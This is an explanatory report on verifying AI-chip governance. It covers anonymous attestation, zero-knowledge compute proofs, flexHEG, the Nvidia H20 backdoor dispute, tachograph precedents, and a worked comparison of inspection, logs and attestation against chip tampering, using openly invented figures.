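An ordinary attestation identifies the chip. With a group signature, a chip can instead prove that it is one of a large group of genuine chips without revealing which one. Intel used such a scheme, Enhanced Privacy ID (EPID), for attestations from its SGX enclaves. Each chip has its own secret key, but the verifier checks every signature with the same public key.

The verifier also has to stop one chip from answering on behalf of many. In EPID it can do this by choosing a label, such as "March 2027", which the chip converts into a number B. The chip then includes a pseudonym in its reply:

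K = B^f

The chip also proves that f is a certified key. Nobody knows a practical way to calculate f from K. A chip that answers twice in March gives the same K both times, but its K for April looks unrelated. If 100,000 chips should answer and the verifier receives 97,000 different pseudonyms, it can tell that 3,000 chips have not answered.

It doesn't know which 3,000, so it can't send an inspector to find them. Some group signatures let a trusted party identify the signer, and a treaty could divide that power among several states. This would help trace a suspicious reply to the chip that sent it, but a chip that doesn't reply produces no signature to trace.

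Anonymity also makes it harder to reject one bad chip. EPID has two methods for this:

- **If the verifier has the chip's secret key**, perhaps because somebody published it, the verifier can calculate B^f and reject any reply with that pseudonym.
- **If the verifier has only a suspicious reply**, it puts that reply's B and K on a list. Every chip must then prove, without revealing f, that its own key did not produce them. With 1,000 entries on the list, each reply needs 1,000 of these proofs.

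Neither method helps against a thief who keeps the key secret and sends replies that look normal. This was a serious weakness when the Foreshadow attack extracted SGX attestation keys in 2018, because without pseudonyms an attacker could use a single leaked key to vouch for any number of false machines. Intel's newer attestation for servers uses ordinary signatures, and the company closed its EPID service for SGX in 2025.

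Details in the reply can also undo the anonymity. If only one chip reported 41 restarts in March and only one reports 41 in April, they are probably the same chip.

### What zero-knowledge proofs can show

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Suppose the law limits a training run to 10^25 operations, and a meter in the hardware has counted x. The hardware signs a commitment to x, a kind of sealed envelope that hides the number but prevents the owner from changing it. The owner then makes a separate commitment to each binary digit of x, and proves that each digit is 0 or 1 and that together they make up x. If 83 digits are enough, the verifier knows that:

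x < 2^83 ≈ 9.7 × 10^24

A proof can show a verifier that a run was within the limit without revealing anything more about its size. A computer can produce such a proof in well under a second. Similar proofs could show that a log contains no failed firmware checks. But if the owner has tampered with the meter, a proof about its reading is still valid but doesn't establish that the run was within the limit.

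Proving that a whole AI calculation was correct takes far more computing time. In 2024, Sun, Li and Zhang took up to 15 minutes to prove one run of a language model with 13 billion parameters, which an AI chip can do in less than a second. Abbaszadeh and colleagues took about as long that year to prove a single training step of an image model with only 10 million parameters. The proofs were small and quick to check, and newer methods are probably faster. But if proving takes even 1,000 times as long as computing, proving a 30-day training run would occupy the same cluster for 82 years.

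A valid proof may also show less than it seems to. According to *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), a "hollow" model can pass zero-knowledge proofs of inference (running a finished model) using little compute. A proof about one declared run also does not rule out a second, undeclared run.

### The flexible hardware-enabled guarantee

The flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, aims for similar privacy by relying on trusted hardware instead of computationally intensive mathematics. It uses the sealed second processor described earlier, which Petrie and colleagues call a guarantee processor. They describe its signed statements as receipts. If three chips contribute to a model, their guarantee processors can add up the operations and report only that the total is below a limit.

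This should work well for quantities, but accurate counting requires some detail. Petrie and Aarne describe a chip that performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to a second chip, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back. If the receipts held only a running total, the first chip's work could be counted twice, giving 5,000 operations instead of 3,000. Each receipt therefore lists each chip's operations separately, which reveals how many chips took part and how they shared the work. The owner can shorten the final receipt to "below the limit", but then nobody can combine it with another receipt without risking double counting.

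Some claims, such as that a model is safe, are too vague for a processor to check, so a person may have to read the detailed records. Petrie and colleagues suggest letting an inspector read them in a controlled room and leave with only what they remember. Petrie and Aarne suggest keeping logs on site unless there is an incident, like an aircraft's black box, or giving regulators access only after a delay, when the secrets are less valuable. If software wrongly flags a lawful workload, the developer might avoid revealing it by showing that a harmless workload triggers the same alarm.

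One location check lets chips stay anonymous, but Petrie and colleagues concede that the authority running the server could refuse to answer chips that don't identify themselves. Owners would then have to identify their chips or lose the use of them.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) claims that the design allows only "deliberate verification, not arbitrary surveillance", because users always know what they are proving and can refuse an illegal demand. That would protect users well against secret spying. They have much less protection if the law makes refusal an offence, or if the chip needs a licence that the authority grants only to owners who answer its demands.

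For now, these claims describe a design. Petrie and Aarne wanted it ready for large-scale use by 2027, but in April 2026 Ansari judged that private verification of workloads on AI chips still needed research and development. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) also notes that full governance built into the chip is not yet available for most hardware.

### Wider reporting through an update

David Dalrymple's original flexHEG idea relied purely on silent enforcement. Chips would enforce agreed rules without sending any reports, and no authority would need to know who owned them or where they were. The rules would also forbid any future rule that made chips report.

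By 2025 Dalrymple and his co-authors thought this was probably infeasible, at least at first. A chip can't observe some things a rule might depend on, such as malicious intent, so authorities would need some information from owners. Nobody could justifiably trust new hardware completely either, so inspectors would have to visit occasionally, and they would need a register of owners and locations. To rule out future reporting, engineers would have to define "reporting" in a formal language and enforce the definition with a firmware layer that nobody could ever correct.

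Critics of audit features can go further and argue that once a chip has an identity, a signing key and a way to send messages, a government needs only a new rule or a firmware update to collect more data. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund makes a similar point in defence of location checks, which it says would simply extend the chips' existing attestation through a software update. If location is that easy to add, a customer's name or an operation count might be too.

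But a silent chip has many of the same parts. If it accepts signed firmware, an update could make it start reporting, so its owner's privacy depends heavily on whether the owner can refuse updates. Petrie and Aarne propose licences that specify a minimum firmware version, so a chip with older firmware would stop working until its owner updated it. This would help spread security patches, but it could also force owners to accept a new reporting rule. Voluntary updates would let owners refuse the reporting rule, but also the security patches.

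Other limits can make it harder to extend an audit feature.

| Limit | What it prevents | How an authority could get round it |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed circuit that signs only short answers | Longer signed reports from chips already sold | Require a different circuit in new chips |
| A one-way connection for licences and updates | Data leaving by the same route | Require a second connection |
| A carried reader | Remote requests at any hour | Send inspectors more often |
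| Public code | Secret additions | Add reporting openly |
| Several states must sign each update | A change by one government alone | Persuade the other states |
| Short retention | New searches of old data | Keep future data for longer |
| A legal limit on use | Lawful use for other purposes | Amend the law |

The fixed circuit is the strongest of these limits for chips already sold. If it signs only one yes-or-no answer a month, malicious firmware would need almost seven years to send an 83-bit operation count through those answers. The firmware could send the count unsigned through another connection, but the verifier would have no proof that the owner hadn't altered it. The circuit's drawback is that nobody can repair it if it has a flaw.

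Requiring several signatures works only while the signing rules stay in force, and Petrie and Aarne point out that an update could change who approves later updates. They also suggest searching old logs again whenever detection software improves, so that cheaters could never be sure they had escaped. Deleting logs early removes that deterrent, but it also prevents regulators from searching old records for something new.

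### The dispute over Nvidia's H20

On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain the security risks of its H20 chip, which Nvidia had developed to comply with American export rules, and to provide supporting documents. Citing unnamed American AI experts, the regulator claimed that Nvidia had mature technology for tracking, locating and remotely disabling its chips. AP's *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips* reported that the Trump administration had lifted its block on sales to China about two weeks before the summons. Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025) reported that the summons was based on China's laws on network security, data security and personal information.

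The translation in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* shows that the statement also referred to American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips. The Chip Security Act was still a bill, so a proposal for future chips was enough to raise suspicion about chips already on sale.

Nvidia told AP that its chips had no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. Its chief security officer, David Reber Jr., repeated the denial within a week, according to MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025). In his post for Nvidia, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, he also opposed adding such features, because they would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". He compared them with the Clipper Chip, a 1990s American encryption chip with built-in government access, in which researchers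 found serious flaws. But he accepted optional monitoring software that the customer controls.

AP's report mentions no technical evidence of a backdoor, and Nvidia's post gives customers no way to check the denial. A buyer who can't examine the firmware can't tell whether it has a well-hidden backdoor until somebody uses it, which is much the same problem a regulator has with a silent chip. Publishing the design and letting outsiders take sample chips apart, as the flexHEG proposal recommends, would give both sides some evidence.

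Trade continued despite the dispute. The United States approved export licences for the more powerful H200 in December 2025, and China had begun approving imports by March 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *US Senators call for a halt to Nvidia GPU exports*.

Nvidia's position on tracking changed more. TRT World described its location software as optional in December 2025, but CBS News reported that it was compulsory for some overseas cloud providers within a year. This doesn't contradict Nvidia's denial, because the software isn't secret and can't disable a chip. But these providers can no longer refuse it without losing something they need from Nvidia, and a government now has a use for the data.

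On 16 November 2026, the US Commerce Department also announced a rule against remote access to advanced AI chips through data centres in other countries, according to NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026). Earlier controls restricted physical sales to China, but Chinese companies could still rent the chips abroad. To enforce the new rule, officials need to know who is using a chip as well as where it is. They could ask cloud companies for that information without changing anything in the chip.

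### Did legal limits protect lorry drivers?

The EU's 2014 tachograph regulation restricted the use of drivers' personal data to checking compliance with the rules on tachographs and on driving and rest times. It also required manufacturers to design tachographs to protect privacy.

The devices now record much more about where drivers go. On the first digital models, drivers entered only the countries where they started and finished work each day. The smart tachograph of 2019 also recorded the vehicle's position after every three hours of driving. According to CORTE, ETF, IRU and SQUARIS, the 2023 version adds the position and time of every border crossing, and of any loading or unloading the driver reports. Since July 2026, vans over 2.5 tonnes have also needed this version for international transport.

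Some of the limits remain in place. Inspectors must still delete most radio data within three hours, and they still can't issue a fine based on a radio reading alone. The 2023 version can share data with other devices by Bluetooth, but those devices need the driver's consent to receive personal data.

In 2020, EU lawmakers loosened the regulation's limit on purpose so that authorities could also use tachographs to enforce other transport laws, including rules on foreign hauliers' domestic deliveries and on pay for drivers working abroad. The radio check was originally a way to find manipulated tachographs, but the newer version also transmits driving times, so inspectors can use it to look for drivers who have worked too long.

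Lawmakers debated the changes openly, and some of the new uses protect drivers from underpayment and exhaustion. But a driver who accepted the 2014 rules could not block the 2020 rules. An owner of AI chips would be in the same position if the only protection were a law that the legislature could amend.

### Inspections without audit data

Supporters of audit features argue that a regulator with no data from chips may resort to more intrusive methods. American officials used such methods to investigate Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of smuggling. According to NPR, they asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to the company, carried out an in-person inspection and interviewed the chief executive. But they already suspected a violation, so they might have done all this even if every chip had sent regular attestations.

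The argument is stronger for routine checks. To estimate how many chips lack a security patch, inspectors might examine a random sample of 300, which could take them into about 95 of 100 data centres. They would see the buildings, the equipment and perhaps the names of customers. If each owner's monthly file instead included a signed report from every chip on whether it had the patch, the regulator could count the unpatched chips without entering any building, as long as the signing keys were safe. It would still have to visit some sites to look for tampering that attestation can't detect, but it could visit less often.

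## Choosing an audit design: a worked comparison

The number of inspections a regulator needs depends on the failure it wants to catch. Suppose 100,000 registered chips have a link limit, and the regulator is choosing among four designs: silent enforcement alone, or silent enforcement with random inspections, with random inspections and a log that inspectors read during them, or with on-demand attestation.

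### The assumptions

All the inputs below are invented. They allow a comparison of the designs, but they don't predict how a real fleet would perform.

- There are 100 owners with 1,000 chips each, in one data centre per owner. No chip is missing from the register.
- Inspectors can examine 300 chips a year. For random inspection, with or without a log, they draw 25 chips each month. This takes about 267 site visits a year, because most of the 25 are in different buildings.
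- Under attestation, every chip gets a request on a random day each month. Inspectors spend their 300 examinations on chips that don't answer and whose owners can't explain why. They also visit any chip whose reply looks wrong.

The fleet then suffers one of three failures, which lasts all year:

- Tampering one by one: owners physically tamper with 1,000 chips, or 1% of the fleet.
- Class break: five owners, or 5%, run the same firmware exploit on all 5,000 of their chips.
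- Stolen keys: owners tamper with 1,000 chips and also extract the attestation keys, so they can forge replies and new log entries.

As in the earlier inspection example, each kind of check reveals the owners' method either on every affected chip or on none. The table gives the chance that each kind reveals it.

| Failure | Inspection | Inspection with a log | Attestation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tampering one by one | 50% | 70% | 30% |
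| Class break | 20% | 50% | 60% |
| Stolen keys | 50% | 50% | 0% |

Inspectors are bad at detecting firmware exploits, which leave no physical mark. Attestation often misses altered circuits because they usually don't change the firmware hash. In this example, we assume pessimistically that a log is useless once the owner can forge entries.

### The results

A random inspection succeeds only if it includes an affected chip and uses a check that reveals the method. For tampering with chips one by one, the chance of success is 95% × 50%, or about 48%. The percentages below are the chance of at least one correct finding within a year, and the month is when a successful audit would typically make its first finding.

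| Design | Tampering one by one | Class break | Stolen keys | Inspectors' work per year | What the verifier learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silence alone | 0% | 0% | 0% | None | The register of owners and locations |
| Random inspection | 48%, month 3 | 20%, month 1 | 48%, month 3 | 300 chips, 267 visits | The register, and what inspectors see on site |
| Inspected log | 67%, month 3 | 50%, month 1 | 48%, month 3 | The same, plus reading 300 logs | The same, plus the history of 300 chips |
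| On-demand attestation | 30%, month 1 | 60%, month 1 | 0% | Up to 300 silent chips, plus suspicious replies | The register, and every chip's firmware and settings each month |

The zeros for silence alone leave out evidence from outside the chip, such as a whistleblower.

An owner who knows how the audit works will choose the failure it is least likely to detect. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* applies this reasoning to treaties and concludes that a regime's chance of detecting a violation is roughly that of its weakest part. By that standard the log is the best of the four designs, because its lowest figure is 48%, compared with 20% for random inspection and zero for attestation. But some owners won't have the skill to steal keys or find a class break, and attestation is more useful against them than its zero suggests.

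### The ranking that changes most easily

Doubling the number of random inspections to 600 raises the chance of detecting tampering one by one only from 48% to 50%.

The number of tampered chips matters much more. If owners tamper with ten chips instead of 1,000, the chance of detection falls to 1.5% with random inspection and 2% with a log. It stays at 30% with attestation, because the verifier questions every chip. Attestation therefore goes from the worst of the three audits to the best. With these inputs, attestation overtakes random inspection below about 300 tampered chips and the log below about 190.

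*Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) describes the same weakness in random audits generally. An auditor who selects each item with 10% probability has a greater than 99% chance of selecting at least one of fifty bad items, but only a 10% chance of selecting a single bad item. A regulator worried about a few relay chips should therefore give more weight to attestation.

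Against a class break, attestation also loses its advantage over the log if it reveals 40% of such exploits instead of 60%. That could easily happen if attackers load their code after the chip has measured its firmware.

### Combining random and directed checks

A regulator can use attestation to direct its inspectors to chips that don't report, run old firmware or restart without explanation. But if inspectors choose chips only on the basis of reports, an owner who can forge reports will never be inspected. Some inspections therefore have to be random, and the random selection must include chips with perfect reports.

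Suppose the chips have both a log and attestation, and the regulator divides its 300 examinations between randomly drawn chips and silent ones. If the methods that attestation misses are no harder than others for inspectors to recognise, the chances of detection are:

| Random examinations | Examinations of silent chips | Tampering one by one | Class break | Stolen keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 30% | 60% | 0% |
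| 75 | 225 | 56% | 80% | 26% |
| 150 | 150 | 68% | 80% | 39% |
| 300 | 0 | 77% | 80% | 48% |

The first 75 random examinations provide more than half the protection against stolen keys that all 300 would. If 300 silent chips need a visit, the other 225 examinations still cover three-quarters of them. Making every examination random would be a mistake, because an owner could then disconnect a chip and escape both kinds of check unless inspectors happened to draw it.

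Inspectors should compare what they find on each randomly drawn chip with its latest attestation. If a tampered chip has been sending clean reports, the verifier should distrust that chip's reports and question those from other chips of the same design.

These figures overstate the chance of detection if a skilled attacker prepares for both kinds of check. Suppose the tampering methods that inspectors detect easily are the same ones that attestation detects easily. With 150 random examinations, the chance of detection falls from 68% to 61% for tampering with chips one by one, and from 80% to 60% for the class break.

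### How much certainty is enough

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) points out that no treaty has ever been perfectly verifiable. It treats the required level of certainty as a political choice, to be weighed against time, cost and security risks. States can then make checks more or less intensive to reach the level they choose.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* mentions 90% confidence as a level that a verifier might accept. The audit needed to reach it depends on how suspicious the verifier is at the start. Suppose a domestic regulator thinks there is a 20% chance that owners have tampered with 1% of the chips. If the combined audit with 150 random examinations finds nothing, that suspicion falls to about 7%, so the regulator is about 93% confident that no such tampering has happened. A government that starts out thinking there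 is a 50% chance that a rival state has done the same would be only 76% confident after the same result. To reach 90%, it would need an audit with an 89% chance of detecting the tampering.

More random inspections can't raise the detection rate enough. Even if inspectors examined every chip, the combined audit would detect tampering only 79% of the time, because some tampering methods would escape every check. The government needs a different kind of evidence. If it kept the 150 random examinations and added an independent check that revealed 65% of tampering, the detection rate would just reach 89%.

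The register also has to be complete. Harack and colleagues ask how worried a verifier should be if a perfect system covers only 80% of a state's computing hardware. In this example, that would leave another 25,000 chips outside the register. If they were H100s without a link limit, they could complete a run of 10^25 operations in about five days at full speed, and even a perfect audit of the registered chips would not reveal it.

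### Cooperative firms and risky exports

A domestic regulator dealing with cooperative firms could rely mainly on attestation, with perhaps 75 random examinations a year. The regulator can locate these firms, which have reputations to protect and a legal duty to answer, and most will install a patch when asked. Ansari rates workload attestation by secure enclaves as a strong fit for domestic regulation, though he says it needs more research to be secure enough for this use.

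Exports to places with a high risk of diversion are harder to audit because the owner may vanish. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) describes a reported case in which a smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia and ordered 2,400 AI chips. The smuggler installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors, then shipped them to China. A single inspection before the chips left would have found them all in place.

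Avellar suggests random return requests as a cheaper alternative to site visits. The idea resembles Shavit's neutral inspection site. Owners send the chosen chips to the regulator at short notice, and the regulator checks them against its records and returns them. Data centres already remove and replace failed chips, so the requests would add little to that work.

If 2,400 of the 100,000 chips had gone to China, 25 return requests a month would have a 46% chance of selecting at least one of them in the first month, and an 84% chance within three months. Inspectors would avoid the 267 site visits. But an owner could remove a firmware exploit before sending in a chip, so return requests are a better test of where chips are than of whether the link limit works. A regulator could add monthly attestation with a delay check, and treat silence from a new company with no trading history as urgent.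 CNAS points out that setting up a shell company can take hours or days, while investigators may need years to uncover what it does.

### When to put the audit equipment outside the chip

In a treaty between rivals, each side may distrust the other's chips altogether. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says that international inspectors may have to study the chip designs and confirm that a few randomly selected chips match them. Harack and colleagues expect chip companies to resist, because the checks could expose extremely valuable trade secrets.

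Equipment outside the chip avoids part of this problem. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes two kinds:

- Network taps record a random sample of the data passing between chips or servers. The verifier then checks whether it fits the work the owner has declared.
- Analogue sensors measure quantities such as power use. The verifier uses them to estimate how much computing took place and compares that with the declared total.

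A separate auditing device doesn't also have to be a fast AI chip, so its designers can concentrate on security. The verifier can buy the parts from suppliers it trusts and add them to chips already in use. This would be particularly valuable after a class break in the chips' circuitry, which no update can repair, because replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

A network tap suits the link limit especially well because it can directly measure the traffic leaving a pod, which is what the rule restricts. With 64 chips to a pod, the fleet would need about 1,560 taps. A stolen attestation key wouldn't help an owner fool the taps, but the owner might run an extra cable around one, so inspectors would still have to check the wiring.

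Taps inside the pods would be much harder to build. Harack and colleagues think it impractical to record all traffic between the devices in a data centre, and prefer to monitor what enters and leaves a pod or the whole building. In their design, the network equipment sends the verifier cryptographic commitments to the data. The owner keeps the data and can later prove, in a secure facility, that it complied with the rules.

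Sensors are easier to install but less precise. If power readings could be off by 5%, an owner of the whole fleet could hide the full-time work of 5,000 chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* therefore recommends outside equipment mainly where a small amount of undeclared computing would do little harm. Small amounts may do little harm early in a treaty, but developers need less computing each year to reach a given capability, so the acceptable error will shrink.

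The owner also has to trust that the equipment isn't being used to spy. Power measurements taken 1,000 times a second can leak data from a chip running an AI model, although Harack and colleagues consider totals over longer periods much safer. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes that both sides use the same simple, public design, take a random sample of devices apart, and physically limit what the devices can transmit.

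On-chip equipment is still better where small violations matter, or where traffic is encrypted and the owner won't share the key. It can also stop a violation, whereas most outside monitors can only report one.

### Is tamper evidence the right standard?

Ansari argues for tamper-evident chips because he thinks editing silicon chip by chip is too expensive to do on a large scale, even for a state. He thinks it is enough for such an attack to leave evidence, which inspectors could find by examining the chip, cutting it open or comparing it with the register. According to Harack and colleagues, tamper evidence should also be relatively easy to negotiate, because most forms don't affect the inspected side's security.

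The standard works only if someone checks for evidence of tampering. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* requires random inspections of any chip whose secure boot is tamper-evident but not tamper-proof. Harack and colleagues expect intensive inspections at first, followed by inspections at random, when equipment changes, and when the other side raises a challenge.

Ansari himself notes that physical inspections take a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. In the worked example, random inspection typically finds tampering in the third month, by which time an owner could have finished two 30-day training runs. Inspectors would need to examine 299 chips a month to have a 95% chance of examining at least one of the 1,000 tampered chips within a month. That would take about 1,140 site visits a year instead of 267, and inspectors would still have to recognise the tampering.

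Seals also can't reveal firmware exploits or factory back doors. Once inspectors have compared sample chips with a trusted design, seals can only help show that nobody has altered the chips since.

Tamper evidence also does not restrain a state that is ready to leave the treaty, because that state could break every seal on the same day. The other side could then stop the chips only if the chips needed licences to run and the licence check survived the tampering.
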